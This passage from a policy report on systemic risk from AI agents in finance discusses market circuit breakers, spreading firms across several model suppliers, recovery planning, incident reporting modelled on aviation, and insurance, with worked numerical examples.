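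In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, the only one of the three measures that a company can adopt alone, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual restraint can hold without a regulator when the danger is high enough for both firms. The events of 2026 haven't tested this prediction, because each company paused after its own accident and none waited for the others.

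### Circuit breakers for AI

In her speech of 30 June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets with AI agents need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a crash. She did not propose a trigger or design. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations of AI traders to learn which features of agents lead to herding. Breeden said the work could also explore possible guardrails.

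A regulator would have to choose between halting all trading and halting only the AI agents. Existing market-wide halts stop everyone, and their record in the United States and China is mixed. Halting only the agents requires a reliable way to identify their orders, and could make a fall worse. Suppose investors want to sell 100 shares and others want to buy 80. If agents account for 60 of the sales and 56 of the purchases, stopping them leaves 40 shares for sale and buyers for only 24. The proportion of shares on offer that have buyers falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The halt would help if the faulty agents were mostly sellers, but a regulator might not know that in time.

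At the same forum, Adrian (2026), of the IMF, warned that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets than on exchanges. He added that interactions between trading agents may be hard to monitor as they happen. Both difficulties are greater outside finance, where there is often no central place to stop an agent.

There may still be time for experiments because, according to Breeden, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, although she thinks this could change quickly. She also raised the possibility of building public policy aims into the agents' objectives, which might prevent herding instead of interrupting it. Nobody has shown that this works when the aims conflict with profit.

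### Using several suppliers

Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting shared dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three developers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments.

Suppose a thousand firms use agents from one supplier, and there is a 3 per cent chance each year that a fault makes all of them fail. The table compares this with dividing the firms equally among four suppliers, each with the same 3 per cent risk.

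| Arrangement | Chance that all 1,000 firms fail together | Chance that at least one supplier's 250 firms fail separately |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 3% | – |
| Four suppliers, unrelated faults | Practically none | 11.5% |
| Four suppliers, half the risk from faults they share | 1.5% | 5.9% |

Every row averages 30 failures a year, but diversity spreads them across more frequent, smaller incidents. This is worthwhile if damage grows faster than the number of victims. For example, the cloud provider that needed 50 days to restore a thousand databases would need about 13 days to restore 250 at the same rate.

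Having fewer firms share a foundation model can also make attacks less profitable. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a shared foundation model attracts attackers when the gain from an attack grows with the number of users but the cost does not. For example, an attack that costs $2 million to prepare and earns $5,000 per victim would be profitable against 1,000 firms but not against 250.

Ross and colleagues found that capable models make similar errors regardless of who makes them, which would put the real world nearer the last row. But their experiment concerned judgements about trading. A faulty update or an outage normally affects only one supplier's models, so using several suppliers should help against those problems even if all the models reason alike. This narrows the disagreement. To settle what remains, researchers could take agents from several suppliers, set up as real firms use them,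 and give them the same misleading documents, malicious messages and unusual data. If two agents from different suppliers fail together almost as often as two from the same supplier, a rule limiting each supplier's share would do little about those failures.

Using two suppliers doesn't automatically make a firm safer. If a task needs both models, it fails when either one does. The second supplier helps only if it can replace the first and staff have practised making the switch.

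European regulators have so far preferred to supervise large suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on technology risk in finance, they named 19 companies as critical in 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. No specialist AI company is on the list, but officials expect one to join it, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Supervision did not prevent the Google Cloud outage of October 2026 or the Microsoft outage of November. This is weak evidence against supervision, because nobody knows how many other outages it prevented, but it suggests that firms still need a way to keep operating when a supervised supplier fails.

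### Recovery from simultaneous failures

On 31 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, asking governments to make safe release of advanced models a priority. In passages that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, he also asked financial firms and technology companies to prepare for disruption at many firms at once. He said they should be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines without relying on anything an attacker may have damaged. Martin relates the letter to a scenario in Britain's *National Risk Register*, in which an attack overwrites financial data and restoring it could take years. Customers who no longer trusted their balances might then withdraw their money, causing a bank run.

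Buch (2026) set the ECB's October deadline for banks' plans in a July letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*. She suggested exercises in which an unknown flaw exposes many systems or a cloud service fails, and postponed a routine questionnaire by five months so that technical staff could concentrate on the work. The ECB also plans to compare the banks' plans. This may be the most useful part for systemic risk, because a supervisor with all the plans can see when many banks are counting on the same recovery company, which a single bank cannot.

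Breeden went further, suggesting that banks could take over one another's basic functions, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme of 2022, or keep completely separate backup systems. She compared this with deposit insurance, which lets customers reach their money after a bank fails financially. Having banks take over for one another would work when a few fail and the others do not share the fault, but banks that use the same broken component would need help themselves.

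Preparations started from a poor position. The ECB's annual review found cyber or other technology weaknesses at 92 per cent of lenders (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*), though the figure doesn't show how serious they were. The ESRB raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). These are expert judgements about danger and don't show whether any recovery plan would work.

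Buch asked banks to install fixes faster while keeping their systems stable, two goals that can conflict. In December, Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested that regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security patches. A deadline would help against attackers, but if every bank installed the same patch on the same day, a fault in it would affect them all, much as CrowdStrike's update affected its customers. Regulators could stage the release across the industry by giving a small group of banks an earlier deadline and letting the rest follow a day or two later, but the later banks would be exposed for longer.

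One non-technical suggestion from the ECB is that banks advise customers to keep enough cash in case their bank stops working. This advice is sensible in normal times, but giving it during an outage could start a bank run.

### Incident reporting

In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. The airline warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots and controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which is not their regulator. NASA removes the names and warns others of the danger. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

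Companies that use AI agents face a similar problem, because the first firm to suffer from a fault may be the only one that knows about it. Existing rules mainly cover serious incidents, and few deal specifically with AI.

| Rule | Who must report | What and when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | Major technology incidents, within 4 hours of classifying them as major and 24 hours of noticing them |
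| US banking regulators' rule | Banks | Serious computer incidents, within 36 hours |
| SEC disclosure rule | Listed companies in the US | Cyber incidents important to investors, within four business days of reaching that judgement |
| California's law on frontier AI | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |

PocketOS would probably not have had to report its lost database under any of these rules. The thresholds also apply to the harm from a single incident, so if two hundred firms each lose a few hours to the same flaw, none is legally required to report it.

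*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database under the American standards agency NIST, modelled on aviation's incident reporting system. The database would be far more useful if each report included the model version and the time of the failure, because analysts could then see that two hundred small losses came from a single fault. Reed and colleagues found that a firm that monitors its agents closely collects evidence against itself, a problem that anonymity would also reduce.

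Aviation's experience with voluntary reporting is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes if it is safe to do so, and that one crew's report can warn another. It is weaker evidence of how many lives this saved, because flying became safer for many reasons over the same decades and voluntary reports can't measure how often a problem occurs. Aviation also changes slowly. A warning about a runway may be useful for years, but a warning about an agent may be out of date after the next model update, so a reporting system for AI would need to be much faster.

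### Insurance

Insurers could make firms more careful by charging less to those with good controls. They are well suited to covering accidents that happen independently. If a thousand firms each have an independent 1 per cent chance each year of a $1 million loss, an insurer expects ten claims a year. The chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 1 in 500, so about $20 million would almost always be enough to pay them. If keeping that money available costs 5 per cent a year, each firm pays about $1,000 on top of its expected loss of $10,000.

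Now suppose the 1 per cent is the chance that a common fault hits all thousand firms. The expected loss is still $10,000 each, but the insurer must have $1 billion available, which adds $50,000 to the price of every policy. Few firms would pay $60,000 to insure against an average loss of $10,000, so insurers have good reason to exclude such faults from coverage.

Many insurers don't yet know how much risk from AI agents they carry. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most cover for agents is "silent", meaning that older policies neither include nor exclude AI, so the insurer may have to pay for losses it never priced. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys differed in their questions and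 respondents, but the gap is still worrying.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Since January 2026, they have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, whose forms many American insurers use, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as those from failures at a customer's model supplier. This keeps insurers solvent, but it leaves the losses that matter for systemic risk uninsured. An insurer that won't pay for a supplier's failure also has little reason to check how much its customers depend on that supplier.

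The report's lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and many of his co-authors come from insurers, so its optimism about the market warrants some caution. It forecasts that cover worth billions of dollars will be possible by 2030 if insurers pool their incident data and model catastrophes together. For the largest losses, it suggests catastrophe bonds, government backstops, and a mutual insurer that the developers of advanced models would own and buy cover from. It cites the example of terrorism cover, which insurers withdrew after the September 2001 attacks, holding up construction and aviation. A sudden withdrawal of AI cover during a crisis could likewise add to the damage. The objection to a government backstop is that taxpayers would bear the cost of a failure, which enlarges the externality unless developers and users pay for the guarantee in advance.

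### Which measures have the best support

This ranking, from strongest to weakest, is a judgement about the evidence and not about how useful each measure could become.

| Measure | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Decades of use in aviation | Whether warnings can keep up with changing models |
| Several suppliers | Outages in which other systems kept running | How often different models make the same error |
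| Restricted first release | Many repairs after the release of Mythos | No comparison to show how much time it bought |
| Recovery planning | Recoveries from ordinary outages | Restoring many firms at once |
| Insurance | Long experience with independent losses | Cover for common faults |
| Pauses | A few cases at two companies | Any effect on agents already in use |
| Circuit breakers for AI | Trading halts, as a distant precedent | Everything specific to AI agents |

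The order of the middle rows is debatable. Recovery planning would rank higher if supervisors published the results of a realistic exercise, and restricted release would rank lower if attackers turned out to have had similar tools all along.

Nobody has yet tried a market-wide halt designed for AI agents, a pause agreed between rival developers, staggered patching deadlines for a whole industry, or a public backstop for AI losses. Testing most of these would take years or require a crisis. Recovery from a supplier's failure is easier to test. A supervisor could tell fifty banks one morning that their main AI supplier had failed, have each switch a copy of one important service to its backup, and count how many were working by evening.
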